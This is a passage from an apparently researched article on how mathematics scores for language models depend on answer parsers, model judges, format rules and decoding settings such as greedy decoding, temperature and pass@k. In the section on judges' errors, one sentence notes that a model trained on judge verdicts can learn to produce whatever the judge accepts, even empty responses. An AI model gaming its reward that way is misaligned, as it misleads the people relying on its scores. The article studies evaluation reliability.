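- Scorer B does the same, but looks for a box if it doesn't find "Answer:".
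- Scorer C is Math-Verify with its default settings, applied to the whole response.

| Model | Test set | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
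| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

Changing only the scorer changes Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by 77.80 points. Recognizing `\boxed{}` adds 59.60 points, or 2,384 of the 4,000 responses. Moving from scorer B to scorer C adds another 18.20 points, or 728 responses, which Zhou attributes to symbolic comparison. Qwen3-14B scores 16.50 points higher than Qwen3-8B under scorer A, but lower under scorers B and C.

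The 59.60-point difference comes from whether the scorer checks for a box, because scorers A and B are otherwise identical. The 18.20-point difference may have more than one cause, because scorer C also uses a different extractor. For example, if scorer B finds "Answer:" followed by something unusable, it never checks the box, but scorer C might still find the answer there.

Zhou's five examples of answers that only scorer C accepts also suggest a mixture of causes. Three involve algebra: 2√2 for √8, *x*² − 2*x* + 1 for (*x* − 1)², and ½(*p* − *q*) for (*p* − *q*)/2. The fourth, 0.5 against 1/2, needs only a numerical comparison. In the fifth, the model had put brackets around its fraction, which better clean-up could remove. It is therefore safer to credit the 18.20 points to Math-Verify as a whole, though symbolic comparison probably accounts for the largest part. The gap is also far larger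 than the 5% disagreement that *Skywork-Math* found between scoring programs on MATH, so it may partly reflect this prompt and clean-up list.

An earlier post from the same group, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows that the requested format can matter in other ways. The Qwen3 models were run with thinking mode off. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 80.5% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, 78.7% with no format instruction and 60.4% when the prompt asked for "Answer:". Each prompt had a matching scorer, and the "Answer:" scorer missed a correct boxed answer in 9.5% of the 8B model's responses across MATH-500 and the two AIME papers. Counting such responses as correct closes about half of the gap to the boxed prompt for the 8B model, but only about a seventh for the 14B model.

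Sang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason less well. That is possible, but some of the remaining gap could come from the comparison rule, because their "Answer:" scorer required an exact string match and their box scorer tested for equivalence. Zhou's experiment avoids this problem by applying all three scorers to the same responses.

The group found the scoring problem while developing a way to shorten models' reasoning, first published as *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* (2026) and later renamed CRISP. *CRISP* (2026), the page for the released models, reports that Qwen3-8B scored 95.7% on MATH-500 before CRISP training, using a scorer that accepts either answer format. That is much closer to scorer C's 96.35% than to scorer B's 78.15%, which supports the higher figure, although it comes from the same group.

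### Whole numbers need less

AIME answers are whole numbers, so symbolic comparison is rarely needed. Moving from scorer B to scorer C adds between 1.25 and 3.33 points on the AIME papers, or three to eight of the 240 responses in each case. Recognizing the box adds between 62.50 and 74.59 points. Zhou used the same extractors for MATH-500, so the much larger gain there probably has to do with the form of the answers.

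A scorer for GSM8K or for bare sums and products has to find the model's answer, ignore commas, currency signs and a final full stop, and treat 72.00 as 72. It can then require an exact match. An algebra system would add little, and a tolerance would only risk accepting a wrong answer. Decimals need either a tolerance or a question that states how far to round. Symbolic comparison matters for the roots and algebraic expressions in MATH. It also handles fractions, though exact fraction arithmetic is enough to show that 2/4 equals 1/2.

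## How often do parsers misjudge answers, and do model judges do better?

To measure how often a scorer misreads answers, researchers need to collect many responses and have each one scored again by another program, a language model or a person.

### Rescoring 3,751 models

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models with downloadable weights on several tasks. One task used 1,324 MATH problems from the highest difficulty level. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to end its response in the same format, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer passed whatever the model wrote in place of [ANSWER] to SymPy. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this scorer with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models that users had submitted.

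On average, the new scorer credited each model with 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because they usually box their answers and the old scorer couldn't extract boxed answers. The top 20 for mathematics changed almost completely. On the overall leaderboard, which combined all the tasks, the top four stayed in place, but many other models rose 200 places or more.

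The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and a few models gained nearly 90 points on these topics. Hugging Face attributes the gains to answers that are sets or matrices. For the gains near 90 points, an unrecognized answer format is a more likely cause, because the old scorer must have rejected almost everything those models wrote.

The comparison is between two programs, with no human check, so the 4.66 points are a change in score, not an error rate. Judging by the published examples, most of the newly credited answers are probably correct, but Math-Verify makes mistakes too. One row of the company's table shows it extracting 4 from `\boxed{41}`, though that may be a typing error. In March 2025, burtenshaw described the leaderboard as "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face's site, and it is no longer active.

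### Checking the regex against labels

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) had a reference verdict for every response from 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Five tasks were mathematical: GSM8K, MATH, the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and ASDiv, a set of school word problems. The prompt included no worked examples and told the models to end with "Final answer: X". Decoding was greedy, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. A regex extracted the text after "Final answer:", and Math-Verify compared it with the reference answer.

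The reference labels came from a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which was given the question, the response and the reference answer and judged whether the final answer was equivalent to the reference, regardless of the working. Eleven people then labelled a random sample of 3,212 responses and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them. Agreement was 99.1% on GSM8K and 98.6% on MATH. Of the 80 disagreements, a third involved ambiguous answers, 19% were people's reading errors and 17% were the model's. The labels are therefore accurate enough to detect scoring errors of several percentage points, but not to rank two scorers that differ by one point.

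Among the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, Llama-3 70B lost the most accuracy under regex scoring, an average of 30.4 points on the five mathematics tasks. Of these, 29.0 points came from responses in which the regex found no answer, and 1.4 from answers it found but Math-Verify rejected. On MATH, the loss was 73.1 points. The regex found no answer in 92.1% of the model's MATH responses and 25.4% of its GSM8K responses, compared with 18.5% and 1.2% for Llama-3 8B. In the ranking of all 36 models, the 70B model dropped an average of 13.3 places on the mathematics tasks, while the 8B model rose 4.2.

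A parsing failure lowers a model's score only when the missed answer was correct. The regex found no answer in any of Llama-3 1B's responses to AIME 2024, but this lowered the model's score by only 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30, because its other answers were wrong.

Averaged over the 36 models, the regex scorer matched the labels on 94.4% of GSM8K answers. Half of the models had match rates of 98.7% or higher, while five models below 80% accounted for about 70% of all the disagreement. On AIME 2024 the average was 87.7%, but the models solved only about 20% of those problems, so a scorer that rejected every answer would have matched about 80% of the labels.

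On MATH the verdicts matched only 73.3% of the labels, and for most models the errors came mainly from comparing answers rather than extracting them. Qwen-3 8B, for example, lost 27.7 points, 25.0 of them on answers the regex had found. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou's experiment, in which Math-Verify gave the same model 96.35% on MATH-500. The settings differed, but a scorer that regularly marked a quarter of the right answers wrong couldn't have produced that score.

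The way the program passed answers to Math-Verify may have caused these errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show a response from which the regex extracted a boxed 45, but the comparison with the reference answer, also 45, failed. Math-Verify normally handles boxed answers. xiaobanni found that it can also miss LaTeX without dollar signs around it, which would affect many MATH answers but few GSM8K ones. The 73.3% figure therefore applies to this combination of regex, settings and comparison rule, and other regex scorers may do much better on MATH.

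### When parsing is a minor problem

Qian and He's extractor, which tried four rules in turn, left fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K answers unparsed for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 25.4% for Llama-3 70B. A last-number fallback nearly always finds something, so the 0.1% doesn't show how often the extractor found the right number.

Better evidence comes from the models in *BERT-as-a-Judge* whose regex verdicts matched at least 98.7% of the GSM8K labels. On a test like GSM8K, parsing is a minor problem if the model reliably uses a format the extractor recognizes and the differences being measured are much larger than one percentage point. It is no longer minor once models score close to 100% and make few real mistakes.

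Parsing also matters little when the model can't solve the problems. Qian and He tested Tülu-3-8B on recent competition problems and varied how much reasoning it could write before giving its answer. The share of unreadable answers fell from 59.14% with 256 tokens to 0.49% with 2,048. The model still solved almost none of the problems with the higher limit, so the unreadable answers had barely lowered its score.

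### Using a model as the judge

A model judge is a language model that reads the response and the reference answer, usually with the question, and decides whether the response is correct. It can match "one in four" to 0.25 without a rule for that phrase. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a judge to replace symbolic comparison, and presents answers that two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, misjudge. However, running a second model on every response takes more compute, and that model also makes mistakes.

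Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared several judges with the regex scorer on the same responses. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels, averaged over the 36 models. All the judges gave their verdicts without writing reasoning.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex with Math-Verify | 94.4% | 73.3% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 71.2% | 58.7% | 77.6% |
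| Qwen-3 0.6B, trained as a judge | 97.2% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 99.0% | 93.6% | 90.5% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 44.3% | 45.5% | 80.1% |
| Trained encoder, 0.2B | 98.8% | 93.7% | 89.8% |

A small model without special training was a worse judge than the regex on all three tests. Larger judges did better, but the gains levelled off at about 10 billion parameters. JudgeLM 33B did poorly despite its size, apparently because its developers had trained it to rate the quality of responses from 1 to 10, not to check numbers. The researchers counted its ratings above 5 as "correct".

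The encoder in the last row did about as well as judges up to 70 times its size. An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. This one takes the question, response and reference answer and returns the probability that the response is correct, with 0.5 or more counting as a yes. It takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor. Training on roughly a million labelled examples took about 20 GPU-hours, but 100,000 examples worked equally well for mathematics.

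There is a possible circularity here, because Nemotron's labels served both to train the encoder and to test it. The encoder could have learned Nemotron's mistakes and received credit for repeating them. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for estimating agreement with people instead. Let *S* be the share of a scorer's verdicts that match the labels, and *ρ* the share of labels that match human verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, a scorer matches the human one if it agrees with a right label or disagrees with a wrong label. Then

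agreement with people = *ρS* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *S*).

On MATH, *ρ* = 0.986 and *S* = 0.937 for the encoder, so the estimate is 92.5%. The formula assumes that the scorer is equally likely to agree with right and wrong labels, which may not hold for an encoder trained on those labels. If the encoder had copied every wrong label, its agreement with people would be 0.937 − 0.014, or 92.3%. Training on the labels therefore can't explain its 20-point advantage over the regex.

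Leaving all of a model family's responses out of the encoder's training data made little difference to its verdicts on that family. On ASDiv, which was also absent from training, it matched 95.1% of the labels, against 89.2% for the regex. On the AIME exams, though, it was only one or two points better than the regex, and for Ministral-3 14B on AIME 2025 it did worse, at 60.0% against 66.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

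### Judging the answers that the rules reject

Every judge can look good on easy answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested judges only on answers that Math-Verify had failed to accept. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematical training sets, and GPT-4o labelled each response as right or wrong. People checked 1,000 of these labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

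In a first test, three rule-based scorers, including Math-Verify, graded responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They also missed more right answers as the answering model improved. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often difficult to compare.

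The next table shows how judges handled the answers that Math-Verify didn't accept. Precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepted. Both are averages over the four sets.

| Judge | Parameters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.84 | 0.51 |
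| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7B | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| xVerify, trained to judge | 0.5B | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify, trained to judge | 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier, trained to judge | 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 |

About 17% of the answers in this group were right, based on the precision of random guessing. Increasing Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved its precision but not its recall. Training improved both, and the best of the trained judges has only 1.5 billion parameters.

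Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 problems correctly, but the rules miss 14% of the right answers. The model gets credit for 774, so it scores 77.4% instead of 90%. If the best trained judge reviews the 226 rejected answers and accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, it recovers about 108 of the 126 right ones and accepts about 2 of the 100 wrong ones. The score rises to about 88%, compared with about 85% with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

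Huang and colleagues call this two-step arrangement a hybrid verifier. In their test, it raised recall by about 3 points over the rules alone and kept precision above 98%. It could also outperform a judge alone, because small judge models sometimes erred by reasoning too much about simple cases that the rules would have accepted. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* also applies the rules first, so its judge receives only answers that a SymPy-based check has marked wrong. The judge is instructed to say yes if a competent mathematician would accept the answer as having the same mathematical content.

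Accuracy also depends on which responses the rules pass to the judge. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried using the encoder only when the regex had found no answer. On the mathematics tasks this raised agreement with the labels from 87.3% to 89.9%, while the encoder alone reached 93.9%. This method doesn't correct failed comparisons, which were the larger problem on MATH. Whether the judge reviews every response the rules reject or only those with no extracted answer, it never sees wrong answers that the rules have accepted, such as the off-by-one answers in Xin's test.

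Letting a judge reason before its verdict has had mixed results. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that it helps in mathematics and coding when the judge has to check intermediate steps, makes little difference when the right verdict is obvious, and can do harm by introducing irrelevant considerations. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found no benefit, which is compatible with that result because their judges had a reference answer and usually needed only to compare it with the end of the response.

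### The judges' own errors

Unlike rule-based scorers, model judges tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on MATH-500 in which a rule-based scorer rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Applying the formula for observed accuracy to these rates gives the following scores.

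| True accuracy | Score from the rules | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% |

This judge would overrate the weaker model, underrate the stronger one and cut the gap between them from 40 points to 20. The rules would lower both scores but keep a gap of almost 36 points. The judge was much less accurate than the 12- and 14-billion-parameter judges in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, so these rates show the risk of using an untested judge but don't apply to all judges.

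Some judges instead reject many right responses. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, rejected 39.2% of right responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones in another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite. Judges without a reference answer have a harder task because they must assess the solution themselves. One such judge rejected 0.6% of right responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

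Judges can also approve responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi describe tests with single symbols, such as a colon, and with stock openings, such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. This is most dangerous when the verdicts serve as training rewards, because a model can learn to produce whatever its judge accepts. It could also affect an ordinary test, because a token limit can cut off a response just after its opening words.

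Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the mistakes of nine leading models overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. A judge that is accurate on one kind of text may also be less accurate on another. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) asked strong models to grade whole solutions to high school exam problems, a harder task than checking a final answer. Their failure rate was 12.8% on solutions written by language models and 28.7% on solutions written by students.

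A capable judge model with a reference answer is therefore a good way to recover right answers that the rules miss, provided someone has checked its verdicts by hand on similar responses. The rules miss far fewer right answers when the answers are whole numbers in a format that the extractor recognizes.

### Should a right answer in the wrong format count?

So far, a response has counted as misjudged if the scorer rejected a correct final answer. Some evaluators dispute this definition, arguing that following the requested format is part of the task.

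The maintainers of the Open LLM Leaderboard defended that view in September 2024, after a user, SandInTheDunes, asked about the model's strangely low mathematics score in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The maintainers replied that the model gave good answers but ignored the format of the worked examples in the prompt, and that they were deliberately penalizing this. SandInTheDunes objected that a good answer is what counts for real users, even if its format is off. The maintainers answered that users also need models that can copy a format, for instance when writing data in a set layout, and that the penalty shows which models have become too dependent on one format through training.

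The maintainers are right that format can matter. If a payroll program has to read a model's output, an unreadable number is as useless as a wrong one. Their rule also applies to every model equally, and evaluators don't have to guess which number is the model's answer.

A test with one required format poorly measures how well a model follows formats in general. Llama-3 70B did not end most of its MATH responses with the required "Final answer: X", yet on the six multiple-choice tasks in *BERT-as-a-Judge* the regex failed to read at most 7.4% of its answers, and on the four reading tasks at most 0.3%. The model could follow the instruction but for some reason did so much less often in mathematics. A different required ending might have produced a different ranking. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, depended on whether the scorer looked for a box.

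The penalty also makes the mathematics score hard to interpret, since a model that scores 40% may be bad at algebra or may just put its answers in boxes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that keeping to a format is an important skill, but argue that it shouldn't affect a measure of mathematical reasoning. Hugging Face came to much the same view. Its February 2025 post says the old scorer was wrong to reject correct answers in the wrong format, at least for readers who want to know how good a model is at mathematics.

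Evaluators who care about both mathematics and following a format can request a format, judge the mathematics however the answer is written, and report separately how often the model complied. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the 36 models averaged 73.6% on GSM8K both with the "Final answer" instruction and with no format instruction, and on MATH they did slightly better with it (60.2% against 57.3%). An instruction to write only the answer line cut the GSM8K average to 43.1% because it left no room for working.

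## Does greedy decoding show what a model can compute?

Scores depend only on the text a model writes, and the same model writes different text under different decoding rules. Greedy decoding is popular for arithmetic because it needs just one response per problem and usually gives the same response each time. It takes the most likely token at every step, which can produce a worse or better response than the model usually writes, so the result is not necessarily the model's best attempt.

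### How temperature and top-p work

At each position, the model first gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score, *z*ᵢ, known as a logit. The inference engine divides the scores by the temperature *T* and turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

At *T* = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lowering *T* to 0.6 raises the first to 0.975, and raising *T* to 2 reduces it to 0.75. The formula would divide by zero at *T* = 0, so engines take the top token instead.

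Top-p removes the least likely tokens before the draw, and the engine then rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, and top-p is 0.95. The first two add up to 0.85 and the third brings the total to 0.97, so the engine drops the fourth and draws from the other three with probabilities of about 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.

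Removing a few unlikely tokens matters because the model samples many tokens to write out a solution. If each token has a 0.2% chance of sending the working off course, the chance of at least one such token in 150 is 1 − 0.998^150, or about 26%. Greedy decoding avoids these unlikely errors, but when the most likely token is a bad one, it always chooses that token, while sampling might choose a better one.

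### The likeliest tokens may not give the likeliest answer

Suppose a model adds 27 and 24, writing one digit at a time. For the first digit, it gives 4 a probability of 0.55 and 5 a probability of 0.45. After a 4, it is equally likely to write 2 or 3. After a 5, it writes 1 with probability 0.95.

| First digit | Second digit | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.55) | 2 (0.50) | 42 | 0.2750 |
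| 4 (0.55) | 3 (0.50) | 43 | 0.2750 |
| 5 (0.45) | 1 (0.95) | 51 | 0.4275 |
| 5 (0.45) | Any other (0.05) | Other | 0.0225 |

Greedy decoding chooses 4 as the first digit and then writes 42 or 43, depending on how the engine breaks the tie. The most likely answer is 51, which is correct. Sampling at *T* = 1 produces it about 43% of the time, but greedy decoding never does, because it chooses the first digit before the two-digit answers can be compared. Lowering the temperature also makes 51 less likely, reducing its chance to about 40% at *T* = 0.5 and 12% at *T* = 0.1.

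A model that writes 51 as a single token can't make this mistake, but it can make a similar one in its working. Many different workings lead to the same final answer, and the probability of that answer is the sum of their probabilities. Greedy decoding follows only one of them. An exhaustive search is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token continuations.

Greedy decoding can also overstate how reliable a model is. If the answer is one token long and the right token has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding scores 1 on that problem, while sampling at *T* = 1 scores 0.51 on average. If the right token has a probability of 0.49 and a single wrong token has the other 0.51, the scores are 0 and 0.49. A change of 0.02 in probability therefore moves the greedy score from 0 to 1. Across a test set, the gains and losses relative to sampling partly cancel, but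 there is no reason for them to cancel exactly.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost is more than $10 per class he attends. How many classes can he miss? At $10 each, $60 pays for six classes, so he can miss four. The small open model Qwen2-7B answered 4 under greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled responses were wrong.

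However, the reasoning under greedy decoding was muddled. The model divided $60 by ten classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted that 6 from the ten classes. It reached 4 only because the price per class and the number of classes Manny must attend both happen to be 6. Song and colleagues read the example as a sign that sampling can harm reasoning, but it is at least as good a sign that one greedy answer can overstate what a model can work out.

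### One attempt, many attempts and a vote

If a model writes *n* sampled responses to a problem and *c* are right, the evaluator estimates pass@1 as *c*/*n*. The estimate of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, takes more work:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. Suppose a model writes ten responses, three of which are right, and *k* is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five responses, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252 = 0.917, while pass@1 is 0.30.

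The simpler formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*, gives 0.832 with *a* = 0.30. This would be correct if 0.30 were the model's exact success rate. Because 0.30 is an estimate from ten responses, the simpler formula is too low on average, and the formula with combinations corrects for this.

A majority vote over the same ten responses gives the correct answer if the seven wrong answers all differ, but a wrong one if four of them agree. So an evaluator could report 30%, 92%, 100% or 0% for one problem, depending on the measure and on how many of the wrong answers agree.

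Pass@1 measures accuracy for a user who asks once and accepts the answer, and pass@k measures it for a user who can recognize the right answer among *k* candidates. Recognizing the right answer is realistic for computer programs that can be run against tests, but much less so for word problems, where a person who could pick out the right number would hardly need the model. A majority vote requires no knowledge of the answer, so people could use it in practice, though it takes *k* times as much computation. With enough samples at *T* = 1, the vote would return 51 for 27 + 24.

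Voting can change how models compare. In the model card for its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek gives both measures, as percentages on AIME 2024, for smaller Qwen models that it trained on R1's output.

| R1-Distill-Qwen model | pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 |
| 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 |

The 7B model is 17 points behind the 32B model on a single attempt, but they tie with 64 votes. On most of these problems, the 7B model evidently gives the right answer more often than any other, even though many individual attempts are wrong.

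Pass@k should be interpreted with more caution because guessing raises it. If the answer to a question is a whole number from 1 to 10 and a model guesses at random, its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@10 is 65% and its pass@50 is 99.5%. A majority vote over such guesses is still right about 10% of the time. AIME answers are harder to guess because they range from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses include the right one only 6% of the time. Many GSM8K answers are small numbers that a model could reach by combining the figures in the question almost at random.

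Song and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama-2-7B, a weak model by later standards, reached 97.7% on GSM8K when the evaluators kept the best of 256 responses to each problem. They take this as a sign of great untapped potential. But a model that solves a problem in only 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256. The score shows that the model can produce a right answer to nearly every problem, but not that it can tell right answers from wrong ones or that it reached them through sound working.

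The gap between best-of-many and a practical method depends on how well the method chooses among samples. Song and colleagues used reward models, which score the quality of responses, to choose among samples from Llama-3-8B. With eight samples per problem, the chosen answers were more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo's on GSM8K, but far less accurate than if a correct sample had been chosen whenever there was one.

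Pass@k is most informative when compared with pass@1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after extra training. On AIME 2024, the training that produced DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised pass@1 by 9.0 points and pass@10 by 0.2. It seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Another model, S1.1-7B, gained 5.7 points in pass@1 and 13.5 in pass@10, which suggests that training enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The contrast was weaker on AIME 2025, where DeepScaleR gained 4.4 points in pass@1 and 2.2 in pass@10.

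### What happens when only the decoding changes

In 2024 the evidence favoured greedy decoding. Song and colleagues ran the full GSM8K test set once with greedy decoding and 128 times with sampling at temperature 1.0, without a top-p cutoff.

| Model | Greedy | Average of 128 samples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4% | 81.7% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5% | 83.8% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5% | 72.0% | 11.5 |
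| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9% | 81.0% | 1.9 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5% | 73.1% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.1% | 36.5% | 26.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9% | 42.0% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7% | 14.3% | 17.4 |

Every model scored higher with greedy decoding than with sampling, but the margins ranged from less than one point to more than 26, enough to change the ranking. Qwen2-7B is just ahead of Yi-1.5-9B under greedy decoding but behind even Yi-1.5-6B under sampling. Neither ranking is the true one, because greedy decoding hides how often Qwen2-7B would pick a token other than its most likely one, while sampling at a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p cutoff does nothing to limit those picks.

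These models wrote short solutions, with GPT-4-Turbo's averaging about 150 tokens. Later results suggest the opposite for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and 40 problems from AMC 2023, another school competition. They allowed 32,768 tokens per response and averaged several runs at each setting.

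A single model's average score varied by up to 15 points as the temperature rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p held at 0.9. Scores varied by up to 8 points as top-p rose from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 0.8. Higher temperatures improved peak accuracy but made scores less steady from run to run. Higher top-p values generally improved accuracy without making scores less steady.

Greedy decoding probably doesn't account for all of the 15 points. A top-p of 0 leaves only the top token, so both sweeps include greedy decoding, and both include the setting of 0.8 and 0.9. The difference between greedy decoding and that setting should appear in both sweeps, so it is unlikely to be much more than 8 points. The rest would come from other temperatures or from chance, since single runs on 30 problems vary by several points.

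Such shifts matter because researchers use different settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the published AIME 2024 settings of 21 open reasoning models. Eleven used a temperature of 0.6, three used 0.7, one used 0.4 and five used greedy decoding. The list gives no temperature for the last one. A difference between two of these scores may therefore reflect the decoding rules as much as the models.

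Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them the same across tests. This is fairer than imposing one setting on models that respond to it differently. The search should use problems outside the test set, because if an evaluator tries eleven temperatures on AIME itself and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck in that run.

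### Why reasoning models get stuck

The developers of several reasoning models advise against greedy decoding. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that greedy decoding led to more repetition and to results that varied widely between checkpoints (versions saved during training). DeepSeek's researchers therefore sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and reported pass@1 as an average over 64 responses per problem for AIME and 16 for MATH. The model card recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs".

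Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 says "DO NOT use greedy decoding" in thinking mode, because it can worsen performance and cause endless repetition. It recommends the same temperature and top-p as DeepSeek, with a top-k of 20. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises users to leave the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or poorer results, particularly on complex mathematics.

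Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often models loop on AIME 2024 and 2025. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive units of text appeared in it at least 20 times. Every open reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it learned from, looped in 4%.

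Some ordinary instruction-trained models hardly looped. Reasoning models learn from written reasoning full of backtracking and restatement, which gives them more opportunities to loop.

Looping lowers a model's score by less than the share of responses that loop, because loops are more common on the hardest problems, which a model often fails anyway. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests with well-chosen settings, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, so looping could have lowered its score by at most about 29 points, however often it happened.

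Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms, and the first works much like the addition of 27 and 24. Suppose a model is trained on texts that move forward 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. If there are five possible ways forward at some point and the model has not learned which is right, it gives each a probability of 0.14, while returning to the start keeps its full 0.3. Returning is then the most likely single step, even though moving forward is more likely overall. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the start, reaches the same choice and returns again.

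They reproduced this with a small network of about 85 million parameters, trained on a puzzle with five branches, only one of which was right. Under greedy decoding it succeeded 5.48% of the time, less than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. Sampling raised its success only to about 20%, because the network still couldn't identify the right branch. The training texts contained no examples of trying a wrong branch and recovering. When the researchers added such examples, greedy accuracy stayed close to zero, but sampling at a temperature of 1 solved 72.25% of the puzzles.

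In the second mechanism, no step is hard to learn. The training texts contained random choices among the five branches, with a return to try again after each wrong one, so the network should have given each branch a probability of 0.2. It learned slightly uneven probabilities instead, and on consecutive visits to the choice, its top prediction was the same 80.46% of the time. Greedy decoding kept entering the same one or two branches and solved 44.43% of the puzzles, while sampling from the same network solved about 99% at every positive temperature tested. The greedy score is therefore a very poor measure of what this network had learned.

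Real models are more complicated than this puzzle, but some of their loops look similar. When counting the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, an AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same mistake in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again. As a model repeats a passage, it also assigns a higher and higher probability to continuing it, so it becomes less likely to escape the loop.

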